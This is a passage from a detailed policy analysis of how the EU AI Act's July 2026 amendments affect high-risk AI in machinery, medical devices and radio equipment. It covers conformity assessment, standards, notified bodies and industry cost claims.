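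- **Article 3(14)** now defines a safety function. A component has one if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- **Article 6(1b)** brings a system back in if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
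- **Article 6(1c)** concerns the second condition. A product does not meet it if the only reason for third-party assessment is a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The new definition of a safety function and most of the exclusions closely match those in the Commission's May draft. For the four products, the amendments mainly turn the draft's non-binding advice into law. The maker of the quality camera can now rely on Article 6(1a), whereas before July it had only the general definition and the draft. The maker of the packaging-line maintenance tool probably can too, although the article does not mention maintenance.

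The other products keep their classification. The robot's vision model and the car-lift tool exist to prevent injury, so they still have a safety function under the new wording. The mammography program is high-risk as a product, so a narrower definition of a component does not affect it, even if its provider describes it as a way to save radiologists time.

Article 6(1b) limits the exclusions. One of the European Commission's examples is AI that times the closing of lift doors. The provider may intend it only to move passengers efficiently, but a malfunction could crush someone's hand. Such a system is a safety component under both the old definition and the new text.

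The new wording alone takes some systems out of the high-risk class. The clearest cases are in radio equipment, which covers most wireless devices. For example, a smart thermostat might use AI for a safety function, such as shutting off a heater before it overheats. If the thermostat needed a notified body only because it uses the radio spectrum, it could have met both conditions before July, but under Article 6(1c) it no longer meets the second. The effect could be wide because, as the European Commission notes, the Radio Equipment Directive lets manufacturers assess the safety of their devices themselves.

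AI that endangers only property may also lose its high-risk status. Suppose AI adjusts the cycle of a hand-loaded plastics-moulding machine, a type listed in Part B, and a fault could wreck an expensive mould but not hurt anyone. The old definition covered danger to property, so the AI could have been high-risk. Now Article 6(1a) appears to exclude it as performance optimisation, and Article 6(1b) restores only systems that endanger "health and safety". This is open to argument because Article 3(14) still refers to property in both of its tests.

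## How would conformity assessment change?

Moving machinery and medical devices to Section B would keep the sectoral conformity assessment and remove what the AI Act adds to it. Under Section A, a manufacturer already goes through only the product law's procedure, but the assessment must also cover the AI Act's technical requirements and the provider's quality management system. The difference is greatest for manufacturers that are allowed to assess their own products. Under Section A, they lose that option unless they follow standards covering all the AI requirements, and most of those standards are still drafts.

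### What Article 43(3) adds to a sectoral procedure

Article 43(3) connects the AI Act to the product laws in Section A. In the version the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, the provider follows the sectoral procedure, and that assessment includes the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It must also cover the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

Parts of Annex VII, the AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies, also apply. They allow a notified body to examine the data behind the system, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

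Before July, the article required the check against Articles 8 to 15 but did not mention Article 17. The European Parliament and Council call the addition a technical correction, since another article already obliged providers to have a quality management system. But under certain sectoral procedures a notified body examines only the product, so for some manufacturers an audit of the company's procedures would be new.

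| Subject | Article 43(3) before July 2026 | Article 43(3) since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The sectoral one | Unchanged |
| Articles 8 to 15 | Part of the assessment | Unchanged |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Not mentioned | Part of the assessment, with surveillance audits afterwards |
| Notified bodies under sectoral law | May assess AI if their designation included a check of certain AI Act criteria | Same condition, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028 |
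| Self-assessment | Only with standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements | Same condition, plus a statement that high-risk AI alone does not make outside assessment compulsory |
| Products that also fall under Annex III | Not mentioned | The sectoral procedure applies |

### The mammography program, step by step

Medical devices are still in Section A, so as the law stands the provider of the mammography program will face this procedure from August 2028. Annex IX of the MDR, which is open to devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, would work as follows:

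1. The provider compiles a single technical file. It combines what the MDR requires, such as the clinical evaluation, with the AI Act's account of how the developers built, trained and tested the model.
2. The provider extends the quality management system that it already runs under the MDR. Article 17 adds procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data, among other things. Small and medium-sized companies may meet some elements in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked enterprises.
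3. A notified body audits the quality management system and examines technical documentation. The MDR already requires both steps. Under the AI Act the notified body must also judge, for example, whether the training images represent the patients whose scans the program will read.
4. The notified body issues an MDR certificate for the quality management system. A class III device needs another certificate for its technical documentation.
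5. The provider signs one declaration of conformity covering both laws and affixes one CE marking.
6. The notified body returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year.

The provider has one file, one declaration and one or two certificates, much as it would under the MDR alone. Article 43(3) applies the paragraph of Annex VII under which a notified body issues a decision on the quality management system, but not the paragraphs that create a separate AI Act certificate for technical documentation. It does not specify whether the quality management decision needs its own document or can be part of the MDR certificate.

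It is also unclear whether the notified body may sample the AI documentation. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, the MDR allows it to examine the files of representative devices only. Article 43(3) does not mention sampling, and the part of Annex VII that it imports requires the notified body to examine the AI system's documentation. On a strict reading, a company with ten similar image-reading programs in class IIb would need ten examinations of the AI documentation, even where the MDR required fewer.

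### The robot, if machinery had stayed in Section A

The robot arm would have followed a different path depending on its vision model. If the model keeps learning in the customer's factory, the robot is in Part A of the Machinery Regulation's list and always needs a notified body. Its maker can choose between three procedures:

- In a type examination, the notified body examines the design and a specimen. The manufacturer then makes sure that every robot it produces matches the approved type.
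- Under full quality assurance, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing.
- In unit verification, the notified body checks each finished machine, which suits one-off installations.

In each case, the notified body would check whether the arm slows or stops in time to prevent injury. Under Section A, it would also have examined the model itself, including whether the training data included crouching workers and whether the logs would allow an investigator to reconstruct a collision.

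The July change to Article 43(3) would have affected manufacturers that chose type examination most, because that procedure involves no quality system audit and they would have needed one only because of the AI Act. Under full quality assurance, the notified body could have covered much of Article 17 in the audit it was already doing. Germany's February proposal would have gone further and treated that audit as satisfying most of Article 17.

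A robot that learns in use may change enough to need a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires one after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical file. The maker could therefore set limits within which the model may adapt without a new assessment. After a transfer, this rule and the rest of Article 43 would no longer apply. That would probably make little difference, since the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

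On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", a robot with a built-in frozen model would have needed none of these additions.

### When self-assessment depends on AI standards

The problem is harder when a company sells the frozen model as a separate device for detecting people. The device is a Part B product, so its manufacturer can avoid assessment by a notified body only by following machinery standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

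Under Section A, Article 43(3) would have allowed machinery manufacturers to assess their own products only if, as well as machinery standards, they applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. If any requirement was covered by neither, the manufacturer would have had to go to a notified body, however simple the product and however good its own tests.

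The July amendments kept this condition but added to the same paragraph that a high-risk safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to choose outside assessment. A toy maker could rely on that sentence to argue that it may keep assessing its own products before the AI standards are ready. The better reading is that the condition still applies, because otherwise it would have no effect. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council also describe the self-assessment option as relying on harmonised standards to comply with both the sectoral law and the AI Act.

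The condition matters for toys and some other products still in Section A. It makes no difference to the mammography program, because the MDR requires manufacturers of devices above class I to use a notified body even if they follow standards. If a standard is missing, the program's provider will have to discuss at greater length with the notified body what counts as sufficient evidence.

### How far the standards have got

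The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, the European standardisation organisations responsible, missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2025, according to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. On 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development.

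That standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems, known as prEN 18286 while it was a draft. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. It took legal effect only when it was cited, and providers who follow it are now presumed to meet the parts of Article 17 it covers.

EN 18286 does not change self-assessment, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything". The condition in Article 43(3) concerns Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 was written for Article 17. A manufacturer who applies it in full therefore still has no cited standard for any of the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

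The drafts that do matter for self-assessment appear in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg dated July:

| AI Act requirement | Main European standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | In development; draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Data governance and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development |
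| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency to the deployer (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision (Article 15) | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |

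The computer vision standard is relevant to both the robot and the mammography program. The data sheet lists no separate European standard for technical documentation or robustness, so other standards may have to cover them. Such gaps matter because the presumption of conformity extends only to requirements that a cited standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its request to the standardisation organisations.

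CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to catch up. A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will skip the vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then leaves the enquiry comments for the next version, which it starts work on as soon as the first is published. This saves time, but manufacturers may have to build their procedures around a first edition with known weaknesses and revise those procedures later.

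After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews its content and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the law. For EN 18286, this took about three months. CEN-CENELEC was still preparing to launch the enquiry in late October 2025, so the process from enquiry to citation took a little under a year.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the draft standard on risk management went out for enquiry in May 2026. At the same pace, it would be ready for use in spring 2027, more than a year before the duties for products begin. One standard is weak evidence for a forecast, though, and self-assessment will become possible only when the last standard in the set is ready.

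The July amendments also require the Commission to request further standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and a product law together. These are meant to reduce repeated tests and paperwork. But the European Parliament and Council want them to build on the AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal, so the new ones are likely to arrive last.

### Which notified bodies may assess AI

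A manufacturer that cannot assess its own product needs a notified body with the right competence. A testing organisation applies for designation under the AI Act to its country's notifying authority, which examines and supervises such bodies. The organisation must be independent of the companies whose systems it assesses and have permanent access to staff who understand the relevant types of AI, data and the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

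Each notified body is designated only for particular products and technologies. The European Parliament and Council added a list of codes to identify these in July. A notified body for the mammography program would need codes AIP 0111 (AI under the MDR) and AIH 0204 (machine learning that processes images and video). The product codes start at AIP 0102 because machinery, formerly the first entry in Section A, was removed.

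The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, as Marcelin's timeline shows, but national preparations ran late. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council made three changes to help testing organisations qualify.

As the Commission proposed, conformity assessment bodies can now submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and undergo one combined assessment, if the product law provides for it. A body designated under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and the result is valid for all of them. It can also reuse documents from its earlier designations.

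Existing notified bodies may meanwhile assess high-risk AI without an AI Act designation if the authority that designated them under sectoral law has already checked their independence, professional competence and access to AI expertise. A notified body with long experience assessing scanners but no machine learning specialists might not qualify.

These existing bodies must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. The recital describes their interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the duties for products begin. On that reading, a notified body still waiting for a decision on 2 August 2028 could assess the mammography program under the MDR but not under the AI Act. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Since a recital cannot override an article, a body that applied on time has a good argument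 that it may continue, but the legislators left the point open.

### What drops out after a transfer

After a transfer, the sectoral procedure continues without the steps that Article 43 adds.

| Step or document | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral assessment | Required | Required |
| Check against Articles 8 to 15 | Part of the assessment | Drops out |
| Audit against Article 17 | Part of the assessment | Drops out |
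| Notified body's access to data and models under the AI Act | Applies | Drops out; only sectoral powers remain |
| Notified body's designation | Sectoral law and the AI Act, apart from the interim rule | Sectoral law only |
| AI standards as a condition for self-assessment | Apply | Drop out until sectoral law contains AI requirements |
| Technical file | One, with the AI Act's contents | One, without them |
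| Declaration of conformity and CE marking | One of each | One of each |

The number of documents would hardly change. The savings would come from a shorter technical file, fewer questions from the notified body and, for some manufacturers, one less audit.

The mammography program would keep its notified body under the MDR, and the provider could still have to answer questions about training data if the data affected the program's clinical performance. But the notified body would assess the answers against the MDR alone and would not need a designation under the AI Act. That could make it easier to find a notified body if few had obtained the designation by August 2028.

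Machinery has already moved from the AI Act to sectoral law. The self-learning robot must still be assessed by a notified body. The maker of the people-detection device benefits more for now, because it can follow machinery standards and assess the device without a notified body, regardless of what happens to the draft AI standards.

That advantage may be temporary. AI requirements are due to be added to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and a manufacturer will then be able to assess a Part B product alone only if standards or common specifications cover those requirements too. The new requirements must also reflect Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, which the AI Act's own condition for self-assessment leaves out. The maker of the detection device might therefore need a quality management standard as well. Manufacturers will be able to use AI Act standards until machinery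 has its own, but if those standards are incomplete, the maker could still have to go to a notified body.

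## Why does industry call the present rules double regulation?

A manufacturer whose product falls under a law listed in Section A must comply with both that law and the AI Act. Both require risk management, technical documentation, quality management and monitoring after sale, which industry associations call double regulation. They are right that the two laws overlap and that some of their concepts clash. But one product does not normally need two conformity assessments, although some associations claim it does, and the largest cost figures in the debate include much more than the cost of duplicated work.

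Most of the complaints date from 2025 and early 2026, when machinery was still in Section A. Of the products in the German debate, the complaints now apply mainly to medical devices.

### Who complains, and about what

Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, made the broadest complaint in April 2026. According to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), he objected that the AI Act and the Data Act, an EU law on access to data, treat industrial AI like consumer applications and add oversight where sector rules already exist. He also called it "complete nonsense" to treat machine data like personal data, but that remark concerns data law, which a transfer to Section B would not change.

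BDI, the Federation of German Industries, makes the same comparison with consumer applications. The comparison fits the product route poorly because classification under Article 6(1) does not depend on who buys the product.

VDMA, the German mechanical engineering association, warned of "burdensome double regulation" for AI in machinery, according to Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. In March 2026, 48 associations signed the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby for technology companies. They complained of a "double or even triple layer" of regulation for products such as machines with AI-based safety functions, AI-enabled medical devices and radio equipment. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), published in April to defend the transfer, contains the most detailed version of the argument.

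### What companies told researchers

For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) gathered evidence on companies' experiences through 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 stakeholders. They sought a broad range of views, including those of companies in banking, health care, manufacturing and the car industry, and of civil society organisations.

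The interviewees broadly welcomed the AI Act, and Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Act itself "is not the main obstacle". Companies struggled most with the number of overlapping EU laws, particularly where the Act overlaps with the MDR, the Machinery Regulation and financial law. Small companies often could not tell which rules applied to them.

These findings show that companies find the overlap hard to manage, but not how common or expensive the problem is. Fifteen hand-picked interviewees cannot represent European industry, and none had yet had to comply with the high-risk duties. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the work, and the German AI Association supported it.

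Hacker and colleagues recommend moving most of Section A to Section B, but returning any sectoral law to Section A if legislators have not added AI rules to it by 2 August 2028. They note that their recommendations sometimes go beyond what the interviews showed. Some civil society interviewees were wary of the whole exercise. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, said that "simplification" was often a cover for dismantling regulation.

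### The same risk assessed twice

DIGITALEUROPE points out that the MDR already requires risk management, clinical evaluation, quality management and monitoring after sale. The Machinery Regulation already covers risk assessment and reliability. In the mammography program, for example, a missed tumour is a risk under both the MDR and Article 9 of the AI Act. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at Tiplu, told Hacker and colleagues that human oversight was the only "really new" element in the Act. That seems too sweeping, since Article 10 also has detailed rules on bias and representative data.

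Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets a provider add the Act's risk management requirements to the process it already runs under sectoral law, so it does not need two processes. The provider of the mammography program could analyse the missed tumour once and then add whatever the MDR analysis lacks, such as the effect on fundamental rights.

In recital 42 of the July 2026 amending law, the European Parliament and Council concede that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps". A new Article 2(13) also implies some duplication, since it requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit AI Act duties because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. Both provisions are hard to reconcile with recital 37, which states that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them" because it addresses risks specific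 to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by third parties.

Industry's best argument is that a provider may keep a single risk file, but meeting the MDR's rules does not count as meeting Article 9 of the AI Act, so someone still has to check the file against both laws. DIGITALEUROPE calls this a lack of "any mechanism to rationalise overlaps". Banks already have such a mechanism in Article 17(4), which treats a bank that follows financial rules on internal governance as meeting most of the AI Act's quality management duty. Hacker and colleagues note that manufacturers have no equivalent.

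Germany's priority clause would have given manufacturers that credit. VDMA preferred a transfer, but its second choice was a similar rule under which the AI Act would not apply to the extent that a more specific product law covered the same risks. BVMed, the German medical technology association, had already asked for a priority rule in *Simplification* (2025), and traced the idea to a proposal by the European Parliament during the original AI Act negotiations. But Pfister, writing for Siemens Healthineers, argued that such a clause would not work because the boundary between the two laws would remain unclear until the EU's Court of Justice settled it.

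Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the AI requirements part of the sectoral conformity assessment, so DIGITALEUROPE and ZVEI overstate the burden when they say that manufacturers must run two separate assessments. Both associations acknowledge the combined assessment elsewhere in the same documents. A second assessment becomes likely only if the manufacturer's usual notified body is not allowed to assess AI. This could happen because, according to DIGITALEUROPE, only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act. The interim rule adopted in July reduces this risk but does not remove it.

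### Two sets of documents and quality procedures

Article 8(2) lets a provider build the AI Act's tests, reports and documentation into the files and procedures that a product law already requires. Article 17(3) does the same for quality management. Because of these provisions, the mammography program needs only one technical file and one quality management system. The Commission must publish guidelines on using them by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties begin.

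Companies worry about how much documentation they will still have to write. A representative of Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, told Hacker and colleagues about "20 or 50 required documents" it would have to write and keep up to date. Article 8(2) of the AI Act reduces this work only where the product law already requires something similar. If the AI Act requires an account of how developers labelled the training images and the product law does not, writing that account is extra work rather than repeated work.

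Some repetition involves other digital laws. In the same interviews, SAP, a German software company, expected to have to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law. The AI Act already avoids most double reporting for medical devices. Article 73(10) requires their providers to report only incidents that breach obligations protecting fundamental rights, because the MDR covers the rest.

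In its position paper *AI Act Simplification*, the German digital association Bitkom wants to extend Section B to every product law in Annex I, but it also warns of double regulation for cars, which are already in Section B. It expects duplicate documentation, audits and risk management once the AI requirements become part of vehicle law, and wants to remove cars from the annex. This weakens the case for a transfer because, if Bitkom is right, a transfer only moves the duplication into sectoral law, unless the new rules are drafted to avoid it.

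VDMA feared that a halfway solution would create more confusion than it removed, and it preferred the original rules to such a compromise.

### Definitions that do not match

ZVEI (2025) complained that many companies could not tell whether the AI Act covered their products, partly because of mismatched definitions of "safety component", and that checking alone took considerable effort. VDMA proposed limiting the AI Act's definition to parts that a product can work without, as the machinery definition does, but the legislators did not do so in July.

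The laws also use different tests for changes after sale. The AI Act refers to a "substantial modification", while DIGITALEUROPE notes that medical device law uses "significant change" and, in places, "substantial change". If the provider retrains the mammography program for a new scanner, it must assess the same update under both tests and may get different answers. A single technical file does not solve this problem, which comes from having two laws.

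DIGITALEUROPE's other example is less convincing. The association argues that a manufacturer cannot both reduce risk as far as technically feasible, as the AI Act requires, and accept risks that the clinical benefit justifies, as the MDR allows. The provider of the mammography program, for instance, could eliminate nearly all missed tumours by flagging almost every image, but many healthy women would then need further tests.

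However, a sensible reading can satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), despite their different wording. Article 9 of the AI Act also accepts remaining risks that the provider judges acceptable, and the MDR also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Until the Commission or a court confirms this reading, a cautious manufacturer may still pay for legal advice.

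Hacker and colleagues raise a similar objection to Article 15, which requires "accuracy". In medicine, accuracy can mislead. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a program that never flags anyone is right 99.4% of the time. The MDR requires clinical evidence and a favourable balance of benefit and risk. But Article 15 leaves room for the provider to choose a relevant measure, such as the share of cancers found, so the term is clumsy but compatible with the MDR.

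Industry also finds the rules for clinical studies unclear. Under the MDR, doctors can use a device on patients in a clinical investigation before it has a CE marking. BVMed objected that the AI Act does not provide for such investigational devices and that the Commission's official answers did not resolve the issue. Hacker and colleagues also heard from companies that were unsure whether the CE marking had to come before or after the clinical work. The amended Act allows Section A products to be tested in real-world conditions, which probably answers part of this complaint.

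### Two supervisory authorities

Bitkom warns that having several market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act across the EU could lead to conflicting interpretations and duplicated procedures. Hacker and colleagues also report complaints about fragmented responsibilities.

For products in Section A, the AI Act largely avoids a second supervisor. Under Article 74(3), the authority that supervises the product under sectoral law also enforces the AI Act, unless the member state chooses another and ensures that the two coordinate. The authority that inspects the mammography program under the MDR will therefore normally inspect it under the AI Act too. Authorities in different countries may still disagree, but that can happen under the MDR alone.

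### What the cost figures count

Several of the cost figures go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The study modelled the cost of complying with the Commission's first draft of the AI Act by estimating how much time each new task would take. It did not measure what companies had spent, because the law did not yet exist.

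Three other documents supplied or spread the figures in the 2026 debate. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* in 2021. DIGITALEUROPE's director general wrote *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The German AI Association cited the Commission's forecast of savings in a position paper (KIBV, 2026).

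| Figure | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | Renda and colleagues | Setting up and maintaining a quality management system in a company that has none |
| Up to €319,000, then up to €150,000 a year | European Commission, according to the joint industry letter | Compliance costs for a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk AI system |
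| €600,000 | DIGITALEUROPE, from a 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute | Initial costs, including more than €200,000 for certification and about €100,000 for staff |
| €23,850 to €40,400 | European Commission, according to ZVEI | Extra cost of one high-risk product if the company can reuse existing systems |
| €31 billion over five years | Mueller | Cost of the draft AI Act to the whole EU economy |
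| €3.3 billion a year | DIGITALEUROPE, according to Bonefeld-Dahl | Compliance with the AI Act as a whole |
| Savings of up to €1 billion a year | European Commission, according to KIBV | Lower administrative costs from the Omnibus, not from a transfer alone |

The Commission's estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 is probably the most relevant for a maker of medical devices, because the MDR already requires a quality management system. That is at most about an eighth of the €319,000 that the associations quote more often. ZVEI expects the true cost to be higher, and argues that even €40,000 can make industrial AI unattractive because companies sell so few units. If a company sold 20 units of a specialised machine, €40,000 would add €2,000 to the cost of each unit.

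It is unclear where the €600,000 figure comes from. In March, DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories attributed it to the German AI Association's study, but in April DIGITALEUROPE wrote that it had based its numbers on the Commission's methodology. Bonefeld-Dahl lists an "annual operational cost" of €300,000 among the items from the German study, which is hard to reconcile with recurring costs of at most €150,000.

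After the negotiators agreed in May to move machinery, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) described up to €600,000 of first-year costs as "duplicative". But that figure includes the general cost of staff and certification for the AI Act. Only the money spent repeating sectoral work is duplication, and none of these figures shows that amount separately.

The €31 billion figure is even weaker. DIGITALEUROPE presented it as the burden of the "dual-track system" on 2.2 million European manufacturers, but that number includes every manufacturer in Europe, whether or not it makes anything with AI. Five years earlier, Mueller had published the same total, also over five years, as the cost of a draft of the law to the whole economy. DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year would come to only €16.5 billion over five years.

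CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, rejected Mueller's calculation soon after it appeared. It wrote in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a figure of more than €30 billion "grossly exaggerates" the cost. Mueller seemed to have applied a 17% cost increase to all AI investment, although the study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Applying the increase to only that 10% would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% was also meant for companies that did nothing the law required, and most already do some of it, such as testing whether their systems are accurate.

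CEPS also objected to Mueller's estimate that a small company would pay up to €400,000, about 40% of its profits. Mueller had probably added the highest cost of building a new quality management system to the cost of maintaining it for a year. The 2026 letter contains a similar claim of "30–40% profit erosion".

### Delay and abandoned projects

DIGITALEUROPE expects delays like those that followed the move to the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), when certification times rose from 9–12 months to 12–24 months and costs rose by 260%. The comparison is a reasonable warning about introducing a new regime before notified bodies are ready, but the figures don't measure the AI Act's effects, and the MDR is itself a sectoral law.

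Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned it after looking at the AI Act's requirements. According to Bonefeld-Dahl, these include extended documentation, evidence on bias, security tests and monitoring after sale.

Most of these duties would have been additional, and the data protection assessment on the same list comes from data protection law. The camera would also have controlled whether a machine stopped for a person, so someone would have to check that it recognises every worker, which is hardly an issue with a simple light barrier. The example shows that the Act can deter a useful product, but it doesn't show that the company would have done the same work twice.

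Siemens has set aside about €1 billion for industrial AI and expects to spend much of it outside Europe, according to Techzine's *Siemens warns EU regulations are slowing down AI investments*. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, blames EU regulation. This is the company's own explanation of its plans, and Busch also criticised the Data Act, so his remarks don't show how much overlapping product rules affected them.

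### Which burdens are duplication

The remaining complaints describe three different burdens, and a transfer to Section B would affect each one differently.

| Burden | Examples | Effect of a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Real duplication | Checking one risk analysis or quality management system against two laws; judging one software update under two definitions | Can end it, if the new sectoral rules merge the overlapping duties |
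| Extra duties that sectoral law lacks or covers only in general terms | Representative training data, checks for bias, AI-specific logs, measures against automation bias | Suspends them until sectoral law contains equivalents |
| Uncertainty caused by missing standards | Use of a notified body by companies that could otherwise assess their own products; doubt about what evidence will be enough | Postpones the problem until the new sectoral rules apply, and then depends on whether standards are ready |

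Only the first of these is double regulation in the ordinary sense, and Germany's priority clause targeted it. A transfer affects all three, so its supporters can promise larger savings, but some of those savings come from suspending duties rather than ending repetition.

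## Would sector law protect people as well as the AI Act?

As written, the Machinery Regulation and the MDR protect people less well than the AI Act against poor training data, bias and overreliance on a machine's output. But both laws cover more than opponents of the transfer acknowledged. The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on hacking and logs, and the MDR is about as strict as the AI Act on reporting accidents and monitoring devices after sale. A transfer would therefore leave larger gaps in some sectors than in others, and protection would depend on how soon the EU filled them.

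### AI in the twelve product laws

Opponents of the transfer relied heavily on TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), which appeared on 25 March, the day before Parliament adopted its amendment. TÜV AI.Lab is a joint venture of five German testing companies. For each law in Section A, it listed any requirements for AI and judged how far they dealt with risks specific to AI, such as skewed training data, serious errors after slight changes in the input, and blind trust in the system.

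TÜV AI.Lab found no AI requirements in eleven of the twelve laws. The MDR and IVDR do not mention AI, so only their general rules on software design, risk management and performance would apply. The Radio Equipment Directive would cover AI only as ordinary embedded software. The laws on recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment and gas appliances mention neither AI nor software. The current toy directive does not mention them either, and the regulation that replaces it in August 2030 sets no AI requirements, though its recitals refer manufacturers to the AI Act.

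Only the Machinery Regulation had any AI rules. TÜV AI.Lab considered them too narrow because they apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour and to autonomous mobile machines, but not to the fixed, fully trained models common in practice.

DIGITALEUROPE replied that the study describes only current law, and that the EU would add AI requirements to each sectoral law after a transfer. This is a fair account of the plan, but it does not address the concern about what would protect people until those requirements apply.

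The study's method is also weak because counting mentions of AI does not measure protection. The rule that a machine must not start unexpectedly applies whether a simple switch or a neural network controls the machine. The MDR does not mention AI, yet it has much stronger rules on evidence and monitoring than the Machinery Regulation, which does mention it. The companies behind TÜV AI.Lab also stand to earn money from AI assessments, so its findings need checking against the legal texts.

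### The requirements compared

The table compares the AI Act with the Machinery Regulation as the European Parliament and Council adopted it, before the Commission adds any new AI requirements, and with the original text of the MDR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017).

| Subject | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data must suit the purpose and represent the people concerned | Technical file describes the data if sensors control safety functions; no quality standard | No specific rule, but clinical evidence must support the claimed performance |
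| Robustness | System must cope with faults, errors and changing surroundings | Hardware faults and logic errors must not create danger | Software must perform reliably and repeatably |
| Attacks | Covers AI-specific attacks by name | Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts that create danger | General IT security, including protection against unauthorised access |
| Human oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system; covers automation bias | Stop controls, with extra rules for self-evolving and autonomous mobile machines | Design must reduce the risk of user error |
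| Logs | Automatic; providers keep them for at least six months | Safety decisions of self-evolving machines for one year; software versions for five | No general duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Report immediately, but only if the manufacturer suspects a breach and the product is dangerous | Report within 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| Monitoring after sale | Active collection of performance data | Sample tests and a complaints register where appropriate | Active collection of performance data and regular safety reports |
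| Bias and fundamental rights | Part of risk management and data checks | Only where bias endangers health or safety | Mainly where bias affects safety or clinical performance |

### Training data and bias

The widest gap concerns training data. *Simplification Without Deregulation*, an informal paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain opposing both the transfer and a broad priority clause, argued that legislators had not designed the product laws to deal with training data. For machinery, this is nearly right. If sensor data control a machine's safety functions, its technical file must describe, where appropriate, the data and the development, testing and validation processes. The maker of the robot arm would therefore have to document how it trained the vision model, even if the model no longer learns. But no machinery rule requires the training images to include crouching workers. The need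 to include them would arise only indirectly, from the maker's general duty to assess and reduce the risk that the arm hits someone.

The MDR puts more weight on results. If the provider claims that the mammography program works for women of all ages, it needs clinical evidence, whatever images it used for training. This evidence can expose a badly trained model, but a good overall result can hide poor performance in a small group of patients. That is why Article 10 of the AI Act also makes providers look for bias in the data.

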